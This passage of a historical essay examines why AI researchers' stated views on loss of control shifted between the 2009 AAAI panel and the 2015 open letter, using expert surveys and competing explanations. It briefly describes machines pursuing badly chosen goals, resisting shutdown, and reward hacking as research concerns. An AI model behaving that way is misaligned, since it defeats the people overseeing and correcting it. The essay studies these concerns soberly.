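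| How hard is it, compared with other problems in AI? | Much easier, 7%; easier, 19%; as hard, 42%; harder, 23%; much harder, 10% |

AI Impacts took these and other results as "broad support" for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments, and emphasized that a third of respondents thought the problem at least as valuable to work on as other problems. Nearly two-thirds thought it less valuable. Russell had persuaded his colleagues of the first half of his San Juan talk more than of the second. Seventy per cent accepted that he had identified a problem of at least moderate importance, but most of the field did not want to work on it yet.

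Respondents were more favourable to safety research in general. Forty-eight per cent wanted society to give it a higher priority than it had, and 12 per cent wanted a lower one. The survey defined such research broadly, as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI rather than improving its capabilities. Its examples included formal verification, methods for making systems easier to interpret, and research on existential risk. The 2009 panelists had already asked for more work on verification, so a researcher who fully agreed with their interim report could also have told the survey that safety research should have a higher priority.

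In an open question, Grace and her co-authors asked how much of people's worry about AI came from misunderstanding the research, and which misunderstandings mattered most. Of the 74 respondents who named any, 11 mentioned the idea that AI will control people or be in conflict with them. The question did not prompt them to mention control, so the other 63 may have agreed or disagreed that this idea is a misunderstanding.

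### Why the results do not form a trend

| Survey | Date | Population | The machine in question | Timing | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel and colleagues | March 2009 | 21 conference participants, response rate unknown | Passes the Turing test | Even chance by 2040 | Four gave a negative outcome over 60% |
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited authors | 2013 | 29 of 100 | Does most jobs as well as a typical person | Even chance by 2050 | Mean of 8% for "extremely bad" |
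| Etzioni | March 2016 | 80 of 193 AAAI Fellows | Far exceeds the best human minds | 92.5% chose more than 25 years or "never" | Not asked |
| Grace and colleagues | May–June 2016 | 352 of 1,634 conference authors | Does every task better and more cheaply | Even chance within 45 years | Median of 5% for "extremely bad" |

In the 2016 survey, Grace and her co-authors deliberately raised the bar from most jobs to every task, so later dates were to be expected even if nobody had changed their mind. On the question most like the earlier ones, the median answer was 2057, later than in any previous survey AI Impacts knew of. The dates in this table therefore don't show on their own that researchers became less optimistic about progress between 2009 and 2016, the years in which deep learning began to work.

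Small changes in wording also had large effects within the 2016 survey. Respondents asked how long it would take for high-level machine intelligence to have an even chance of existing gave a median of 40 years. Others, asked for the probability within 40 years, gave a median of 30 per cent, not the 50 per cent that would have been consistent. When the questions were about occupations instead of tasks, the median time to an even chance of full automation was 90 years. Only a very large change of opinion between 2009 and 2015 would stand out against differences like these.

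The figures for harm are also hard to compare because Müller and Bostrom reported means, while Grace and her colleagues reported medians. If five researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 1, 2, 5, 10 and 32 per cent, their median would be 5 per cent and their mean 10 per cent. The apparent drop from 8 per cent in 2013 to 5 per cent in 2016 could come entirely from this difference in method.

Half of the respondents in 2016 had worked in the field for six years or less, so many of them were not yet AI researchers when the panel met at Asilomar. Even perfect surveys of the field in 2009 and 2016 could therefore have shown a shift in opinion because of new arrivals, without any individual changing their mind. The 2016 survey also leaned further towards newcomers, since respondents had on average started their doctorates more recently than non-respondents.

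The most serious gap is that nobody surveyed mainstream researchers about loss of control in 2009, so the later answers have no baseline, and better statistics cannot provide one. The only evidence of opinion from that year is the panel's "overall skepticism," which the panel did not quantify.

The surveys are more useful as a description of opinion around 2015. Most researchers expected machines to match people eventually, but not for decades. In a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, which Grace and colleagues mention, the median AI expert gave this an even chance of happening by 2061, so the result does not depend on one sample. The typical researcher thought an intelligence explosion unlikely, accepted that misaligned goals were a real problem, and gave an outcome like human extinction a small probability, with a median of one in twenty. These views are compatible with everything in the open letter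 and with most of what the 2009 panel reported. They fit less well with the panel's "overall comfort", because one in twenty is a high chance for an outcome that bad.

### The change after 2022

AI Impacts has since repeated its survey, so its results can be compared over time, which is impossible for 2009 and 2015. According to the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), nearly all the questions asked in October 2023 were identical to those asked in 2016 and 2022.

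*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues, and describes it as the largest of its kind. Their combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. The corresponding date was about 2061 in the 2016 forecast and 2060 in the 2022 survey, which had 738 respondents. The date barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year.

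Support for safety research also grew. About 70 per cent of respondents in 2023 thought it deserved a higher priority, compared with 48 per cent in 2016, and DailyAI quotes AI Impacts as saying that the share who wanted "much more" priority was "way up". The rise is more striking because spending on safety research had grown in the meantime, so respondents in 2023 wanted an increase from a higher level.

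*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48 per cent still gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5 per cent. This group alone made up about a third of all respondents.

The 2016 sample came from two machine-learning conferences and the 2023 sample from leading AI venues in general, so part of the difference may be due to who took part. The earlier surveys have much bigger problems than this. The best-measured change in expert opinion therefore came roughly eight years after Puerto Rico.

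### AAAI's panel of 2025

AAAI returned to the subject with a second presidential panel, and its website now lists the two together. Francesca Rossi, who had signed the open letter in 2015 as president of IJCAI, convened the new panel as president of AAAI and worked on it with 24 other researchers from the summer of 2024. AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) records that she announced the result at AAAI's 2025 conference. AAAI (2025) published a full report, which the first panel apparently never did.

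Seven members of the new panel had also served in 2009: Dietterich, Etzioni, Horvitz, Mackworth, Selman, Stone and Tambe. The new panel also included Russell, and Yoshua Bengio contributed to its chapter on artificial general intelligence. Unlike the first report, this one had input from two of the best-known researchers who worried about advanced AI.

AAAI asked the first panel to review and respond to fears that people would lose control of intelligent machines. In 2009 Horvitz and Selman treated the most dramatic worries as coming mainly from outside the field. Rossi asked the second panel to describe where AI research was going. Its 17 chapters include one on ethics and safety and one on general intelligence, so the society now treated both as ordinary parts of the field. In her introduction, Rossi wrote that ethics and safety had become central themes at all major AI conferences.

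The panel also surveyed the AAAI community, which the 2009 panel had not done, and 475 people replied. About a fifth were students, 67 per cent worked mainly in academia and 53 per cent were in North America. Respondents chose whether to take part, so they may not represent AAAI's members, let alone the field. But reporting opinions as percentages is more informative than the 2009 report's "overall" and "some panelists", because it shows how large the dissenting minority was.

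Verification is the clearest link between the two reports. The first panel wanted more research on it, and in 2025, 71.7 per cent of those who answered the questions on reasoning rated explainable and verifiable systems as very important. The tone about existing technology had changed, however. In the chapter on factual accuracy and trustworthiness, Henry Kautz wrote that most scientists were pessimistic about solving the problems in these areas soon, and around 60 per cent of the community agreed. Trustworthiness includes robustness and respect for human values. Systems already in wide use fail in these ways, and someone could worry about that without expecting machines to escape human control.

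*Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 76 per cent of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would achieve artificial general intelligence. The 2009 panel had doubted a different claim, that very capable machines would lead to an intelligence explosion. A researcher who expects current methods to fall short may still think that a better method would be dangerous. In the same survey, 77 per cent put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing general intelligence directly, and 23 per cent preferred the direct pursuit.

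In 2009 the *New York Times* headline was more alarming than the panel's report, but in 2025 a headline about the second panel's work was less alarming than its findings. The technology site The Decoder ran the headline *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, which left out that more than three-quarters of the same respondents ranked keeping risk at an acceptable level above reaching general intelligence.

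## Explanations for the difference

Nobody polled mainstream AI researchers about loss of control in 2009, so anyone explaining the change must rely on the dates, statements from the few people who left them in both 2009 and 2015, and the two texts. Six explanations are plausible, and they lead to different expectations about all three kinds of evidence.

### Events from 2011 to the letter

- Around 2011: deep learning starts to produce dramatic advances in speech recognition, visual object recognition and machine translation, by the dating of Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*.
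- 2012: the astrophysicist Martin Rees, Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn found CSER, with the dangers of AI as its main topic, according to *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019).
- August 2013: Russell chairs the panel "What If We Succeed?" at IJCAI.
- Early 2014: Horvitz proposes the One Hundred Year Study to Stanford. Google buys DeepMind the same year.
- 19 April 2014: Russell, Hawking, Tegmark and Wilczek publish their article about the risks of AI.
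- May 2014: FLI begins work.
- Summer 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- October 2014: Musk guesses at MIT that AI is "our biggest existential threat".
- December 2014: Hawking tells the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race".
- January 2015: the Puerto Rico conference and the open letter.

### Technical progress

If technical progress changed researchers' minds, the change should have started after 2011. Panelists who changed their views should mention the new results, and the later text should describe advanced AI as closer than the earlier text did.

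Selman named machine perception as the main reason for the shift, and the dates fit this explanation. The open letter lists speech recognition and image classification among the field's successes. *Artificial intelligence. Fears of an AI pioneer*, an article in the journal *Science*, likewise attributes the change to breakthroughs in machine learning, which brought both research money and new concerns after slow progress had made the old fears seem far-fetched. The texts support this explanation less well, because the research priorities document gives no dates.

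Progress in AI also made it easier to picture a machine pursuing a badly chosen goal. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Russell discussed a DeepMind program that learned within hours to play Atari games better than people, starting with only the image on the screen and the goal of raising the score. If a newborn baby did that, he said, "you would think it was possessed". The program would have pursued a badly chosen score in the same way, and Russell feared this behaviour in more capable machines.

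But people who saw the same results disagreed about them. In *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away*, Markoff (2015) described teams preparing for a robotics contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Like Selman, the contest's manager, Gill Pratt, thought machine perception had made extraordinary progress in the previous five years, but he saw little progress in the "cognition" that robots need for planning and real autonomy. The robots had an hour for eight tasks that would probably take a person less than ten minutes, and they needed guidance from human operators. Sebastian Thrun, the 2009 panelist whose driverless car Selman had called blind, told Markoff that he was a big believer in technology that complements people instead of replacing them.

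This disagreement is consistent with the explanation. In the insurance calculation, progress is a reason to raise *p*, the chance that very capable AI arrives, but it gives little reason to change *q*, the chance that people then lose control. Suppose two researchers both raise *p* from 5 to 20 per cent (the figures are invented). If the first puts *q* at 10 per cent, her estimate of the danger rises from 0.5 to 2 per cent, and she may well start to worry. If the second puts *q* at 0.01 per cent, his estimate rises only from 0.0005 to 0.002 per cent, and he can carry on as before.

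Russell himself did not rate the new results very highly as science. He told the writer Martin Ford, in the interview *Chapter 3. Stuart J. Russell*, that the advances in perception mostly demonstrated ideas from the late 1980s and early 1990s. In 2015 he said one missing piece was the ability to plan with high-level actions, such as "unlock the door", instead of thousands of tiny movements. If researchers solved two or three problems like that, he could see no clear obstacle to human-level AI. Some years later he told de Quetteville, in *Will AI rule the world?*, that at least half a dozen significant steps remained before superintelligence. The two counts may not cover the same things, but he evidently remained concerned even when he listed more obstacles.

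### Investment and deployment

Companies spent far more on AI in 2015 than in 2009. If this spending caused the change in researchers' views, those in industry should have changed their views most, and only the 2015 text should discuss commercial use.

The panelists do not fit this pattern. Horvitz, at Microsoft, signed the letter but did not expect people to lose control of AI, and Ng, at Baidu, remained a skeptic. The three panelists who attended the conference, signed the letter and won FLI grants were all professors. The texts are not much better evidence for the pattern, because AAAI's interim report had already described an acceleration in real-world applications, some of them large-scale.

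The idea of a race was newer. Russell told the IJCAI audience in 2013 that an "industrial and military AI race" was under way. In San Juan he attributed the industrial part to the commercial feedback loop that the open letter describes. He added that commercial and military momentum would only increase, while professional standards take time to develop and global regulation takes longer still. That is a reason to start early, even for someone unsure when human-level AI will arrive.

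Investment also gave influence to people who were already worried. Google paid about $500 million for DeepMind, and according to *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, the company's founders agreed to join only if Google set up an AI ethics board. Shane Legg, one of the founders, had already written in his doctoral dissertation that careful preparation for superintelligent machines might "avert disaster".

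Investment arguably also gave people some reason for reassurance, because companies want products that behave well. Russell accepted much of this argument. He told Quanta Magazine that people would stop buying domestic robots if one or two of them put the family cat in the oven because the fridge was empty. But he did not know whether goals that were good enough for a household robot would remain good enough as machines became more intelligent. The commercial incentive is weaker for those machines, which worry him more, because customers can punish only failures that they notice and survive.

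### The guest list

Perhaps nobody changed their mind, and the Future of Life Institute invited different people from those on the AAAI panel. If so, the new tone should have appeared suddenly in San Juan, people who took part in both meetings should have held the same views throughout, and the texts should differ because different people wrote them.

AI researchers made up only slightly more than a third of the conference guests whose biographies FLI published. Russell, the first-named author on the research priorities document, is not among the twenty-five panelists on AAAI's list. If he had been on the panel, he might have raised the question of what success in AI would mean. He would probably not have made the argument he made in San Juan, because by his own account he became convinced of the issue's importance only by 2013.

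AAAI could have found less skeptical panelists. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, wrote that he had taken the idea of a technological singularity very seriously since 2006. Several participants in the AGI-09 conference, which met within weeks of the panel, gave a high probability to a bad outcome. A panel with more such members would presumably have reported less "overall skepticism", even if opinion in the wider field had been the same.

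The main problem with this explanation is that the field's own institutions took up the subject before FLI existed, so FLI's invitations cannot account for that early interest. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* paid for Russell's IJCAI panel in August 2013, and the speakers included Henry Kautz, who had been president of AAAI from 2010 to 2012. In early 2014, Horvitz listed loss of control as a topic for study.

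Selection could still have started earlier. Russell also chose his panel, and another of its speakers, Anders Sandberg, worked at Bostrom's institute. What organizers publish matters as much as whom they invite. The interim report did not mention McAllester's dissent, and the chairs of a more worried panel could have left out a minority opinion in the same way.

### A request that skeptics could accept

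The letter's request was modest enough that many people could sign it without changing their minds. If this explains the difference, skeptics should be among the signers, the text should avoid disputed claims, and the same request would have attracted signatures in 2009.

The first two expectations hold. Etzioni and LeCun both signed, and the letter mentions neither superintelligence nor catastrophe. Nobody can test the third, but the 2009 panel had already recommended some of the same research.

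People who worried about extinction continued to write in this mild style for years. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports that no technical research agenda known to its authors explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. Much of the existing thinking was informal or non-technical, or did not explicitly mention existential risk. Despite its title, *ARCHES* was not mainly intended to argue that the risk was likely. Its authors hoped that problems in present-day safety and ethics would lead to useful collaborations, which was much the same strategy as that of the 2015 letter.

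The letter's mild wording explains why people signed it, but not why someone circulated it in January 2015. The 2009 panelists could have sent the whole field a letter about verification, but apparently nobody suggested it. A full explanation also needs a reason for the timing, such as Tallinn's money or Tegmark's wish to get researchers working. Adding one is reasonable, since few skeptics would organise a letter about a danger they considered remote, even if they would sign one that someone else had written.

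### Better arguments from respected people

By 2015 the case for worrying about control was more precise than in 2009, and people with more standing were making it. If this changed opinion, concern should have grown after Russell's 2013 talks and Bostrom's 2014 book, people who knew the arguments should have been more worried, and the arguments should appear in the later text.

The texts fit this explanation better than any other. Unlike the interim report, the research priorities document explains why a machine with a badly chosen goal might resist shutdown, cites Bostrom's book, and proposes research on corrigible systems.

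#### Russell's change of emphasis

Russell's history shows that a researcher's interest in the question, belief in the danger and public commitment can be years apart. He and Peter Norvig ended the first edition of their textbook, published in 1995, with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", in which they reached no firm conclusions. They mentioned futurists who thought humanity's survival might matter less once humans had created higher forms of intelligence, and commented, "Something to think about, anyway." Russell later thought that his colleagues had neglected the question because success was too far away.

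By 2010, when the third edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook appeared, many people had begun to consider whether superhuman AI might be bad, but they were mostly outside the field. By 2013 Russell was convinced that the issue belonged in the mainstream and might be the most important one facing humanity. That November he gave a talk to a mostly retired audience at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London. He offered five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future, including everyone dying and everyone living forever, and argued that superintelligent AI would be the biggest.

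Russell recalls this as the first time he tried out his ideas in public. But his IJCAI slides from August already contain the warning that success might be "the last event in human history". He may have meant the first time before a general audience, which would mean his colleagues heard the warning first.

Stuart Russell's public commitment came partly by accident. In April 2014 National Public Radio asked him to comment on *Transcendence*, a film he had not seen. He went to see it and found that it showed anti-AI activists shooting a Berkeley professor of AI. He then wrote an article with Hawking, Tegmark and Wilczek that was presented as a review of the film. He was the only computer scientist of the four. He wrote that he was "publicly committed" after that to the view that AI research might endanger humanity.

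Russell has given more than one reason for his change of view. Quanta Magazine attributed the new urgency to rapid advances, but Russell also said that the community had refined its arguments over the previous few years. He found the argument about value alignment most convincing. He told de Quetteville that he was listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* on the Paris Metro when it occurred to him that the purpose of AI must be to improve the quality of human experience, and that AI does not know what that is. He "tucked" the idea away at the time. TIME traces his campaign against autonomous weapons to a separate source, an email from Human Rights Watch in 2013.

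#### The effect of the arguments on others

Bostrom's book appeared in the summer of 2014, too late to have convinced Russell in 2013 or Horvitz when he wrote his memo early in 2014. Earlier work may have helped, because Russell credited Bostrom and Steve Omohundro with explaining the danger of combining misaligned values with very capable machines.

Russell's slides suggest that his case developed quickly. In August 2013 he quoted Good, called success in AI the biggest event in human history, and asked what people should do. By January 2015 he had an argument about misaligned goals, replies to four objections, and a list of possible remedies. The 2013 slides only introduced a panel, so they may leave out things he already believed.

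McAllester is the clearest case among the 2009 panelists. By 2014 he had taken up "friendly AI", a term he got from people outside the mainstream, and he recommended a blog post on the subject by Ben Goertzel. Etzioni knew Bostrom's argument well enough to dispute it, but it did not persuade him.

Good's and Omohundro's arguments were already available in 2009, but researchers do not read everything that is available, and they may take an argument more seriously from the author of their textbook than from a novelist. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) notes "high-profile endorsements" of AI safety by Russell and Bostrom, but adds that the field was still debating whether and when the dangers would arrive.

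*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which the AI experts least familiar with safety concepts were the least concerned about catastrophe. This is consistent with the idea that exposure to the arguments about AI risk makes researchers more concerned, but those who were already worried may have been more likely to study the arguments.

Russell thought some researchers remained unmoved because they felt threatened by the idea that AI could be dangerous and looked for a reason to dismiss it. This may be true of some of them, but an argument can be correct whatever the motive behind it, and worried researchers could have motives too, such as wanting their subject to be important. Russell told Ford that he had collected between 25 and 30 arguments for ignoring the problem and that none of them made sense. His best example is the claim that people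 could simply switch a dangerous machine off, which he compared to saying that beating a champion Go program is easy because you only have to put your pieces in the right places. This comparison answers the claim about the switch, but not the objections of Littman, or of Dietterich and Horvitz, which concerned the limits of computation.

### Famous warnings and money

Musk and Hawking gave their best-known warnings in the last three months of 2014. If those warnings and Musk's money caused the change among researchers, it should have begun that autumn, panelists should have followed Musk and Hawking's lead, and the two men's fears should appear in the letter.

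The public warnings from Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates came too late to explain the views of the researchers whose views are best documented. Russell, Horvitz and the founders of CSER had all acted by early 2014, and Gates gave his warning on Reddit only after the open letter had appeared. The letter does not include the fears Musk and Hawking expressed.

The dates are more consistent with funding as an explanation. Tallinn helped to pay for the conference, so his support came before the letter. Musk's gift became public only after the letter, but Tegmark remembered the announcement as the climax of the conference, so some guests may have known about the gift when they signed. The gift certainly came before the 300 grant applications. Five panelists won grants, including two who were not early signatories. The 2009 panel had recommended similar research but had no comparable fund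 to offer.

The terms of reference in AAAI's *Report from the Panel Chairs* show that public alarm also helped prompt the 2009 panel, which responded with reassurance. Similar pressure was therefore followed by different responses in 2009 and 2015.

One explanation is that researchers were responding to different alarms. In 2009 the alarm came mainly from films, novels and Kurzweil, and researchers could treat it as a misunderstanding by outsiders. By late 2014 an eminent colleague had publicly endorsed the warning. Scott Alexander describes how the dismissals changed as the warning gained more respectable supporters. Around 2007 people told him to come back when someone other than "random Internet crackpots" believed in the danger. After famous scientists and businessmen had spoken up, people asked why no real experts agreed with them, and he responded with a list of AI researchers who did.

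The alarm did not change how every researcher responded. In January 2015 Dietterich and Horvitz answered the "luminaries" much as the panel had answered the futurists, and Selman said that the letter, too, was meant to calm the press. Celebrities seem to have made it necessary for researchers to respond without determining what they would say. Nor did press coverage consistently follow the celebrities. Markoff's 2009 story about a mostly comfortable panel had a headline about worried scientists, while his 2015 story about the robotics contest quoted Musk, Hawking and Gates but told readers to relax.

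### Histories of the AI safety field

Scholars who describe how AI safety became a field emphasize different causes.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the history of AI safety from philosophers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that turned their concerns into five technical problems. One was *reward hacking*, in which a machine earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. *Mind the Gap!* also stresses the influence of effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good and treats preventing human extinction as a priority. This history supports the explanation that the arguments improved. To some extent it also supports the explanation that researchers were asked for something easier, because they could work on reward hacking without believing in superintelligence.

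*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) gives more weight to deployment. It dates the formal development of AI safety and AI ethics to the mid-2010s, when organisations were adopting AI. It traces the older roots of both fields to safety engineering and the ethics of technology, and the intellectual roots of early alignment work to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. It criticises AI safety for focusing on technology in a way that pushed aside AI's more complex effects on society. That criticism is fair to some later work, but less so to the Puerto Rico conference, which devoted whole sessions to employment and to law and ethics.

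*Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* cites a combination of causes: old concerns about a singularity, recent uses of machine learning in critical infrastructure, endorsements by well-known scholars, and the interest of philanthropists and industry leaders.

Ahmed and colleagues gave a more critical account in a 2024 ethnography. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarizes it as describing the AI safety community as a close-knit network with its own jargon, rooted in effective altruism and "longtermism", the view that people should give great weight to the far future. The network relies heavily on trust and reputation and has a disproportionate influence on policy for its size. The ethnographers warned that members might come to think too much alike. This supports the selection explanation, since a small network with money can decide who attends a meeting.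 But the ethnographers studied forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions years after San Juan, and the network may have grown much tighter by then.

These histories cover the growth of AI safety as a specialised field, which does not show that AI researchers in general changed their minds. The field could have grown from a handful of people to hundreds by recruiting students and newcomers while most established researchers kept the views they held in 2009.

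### The results side by side

| Explanation | Timing | People present in both episodes | The two texts | Mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical progress | Good fit | Mixed: Selman cited it, Ng was unworried | Partial fit: the letter lists the advances, but the longer document gives no dates | Belief about when capable AI will arrive |
| Investment and deployment | Good fit | Poor fit: panelists in industry moved no more than professors | Partial fit: the 2009 report already described growing deployment | Belief about urgency |
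| Guest list | Poor fit: the IJCAI panel and Horvitz's memo came before the conference | Mixed: Horvitz still did not expect loss of control, but Selman reported a wider shift | Good fit: different authors, though both 2009 chairs gave feedback | Selection |
| A request skeptics could accept | Does not explain why 2015 | Good fit: Etzioni and Horvitz signed | Good fit: the letter avoids disputed claims | Willingness to sign |
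| Better arguments from respected people | Good fit for Russell's talks; Bostrom's book came too late for some | Mixed: McAllester took up "friendly AI", Etzioni was unpersuaded | Best fit: the 2015 document explains how control could fail | Belief about control |
| Famous warnings and money | Warnings came too late for Russell and Horvitz; money fits the grants | Mixed: five panelists won grants, but Dietterich and Horvitz answered the warnings with reassurance | Poor fit: the letter does not contain the fears | Willingness to speak and to apply for grants |

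### Belief, willingness to speak, and selection

Some researchers may have worried for years before saying so. *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes Davison, who introduced his thoughts on the singularity by admitting that he might be "going out on a limb" among respectable scientists. Russell also reported that senior colleagues were privately concerned. If such people became more willing to speak after 2013, the field would have sounded more worried even if nobody's opinion had changed.

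A researcher who was privately worried in 2009 and signed the open letter in 2015 has the same public record as one who changed her mind in between. Boden and Mitchell may each fit one of these descriptions or neither, since a skeptic could also sign. Russell, unusually, published an account of when he changed his mind, but he wrote it afterwards, while promoting his position.

Progress and investment are almost impossible to separate as explanations. Better speech recognition attracted companies, which then paid for the data and computers that improved it further. Separating the two would require a period in which only one grew, but both grew between 2011 and 2015.

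The effects of progress in AI and of better arguments are also hard to separate. Russell gave both as reasons, and each reinforced the other. An argument about machines that pursue the wrong goal seems more urgent once a program can teach itself to pursue a goal, and people who know the argument seem likely to find such a program more worrying.

FLI invited people it thought would contribute, and some of them were probably on its list because they had already changed their minds. If so, their presence in San Juan was a result of the change in belief as well as a reason the meeting sounded worried.

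The 2009 panelists discussed these questions by email for several months before they met at Asilomar. Any surviving messages are probably the best evidence left to find, because they would show what each panelist thought before deep learning succeeded and before the 2015 open letter.
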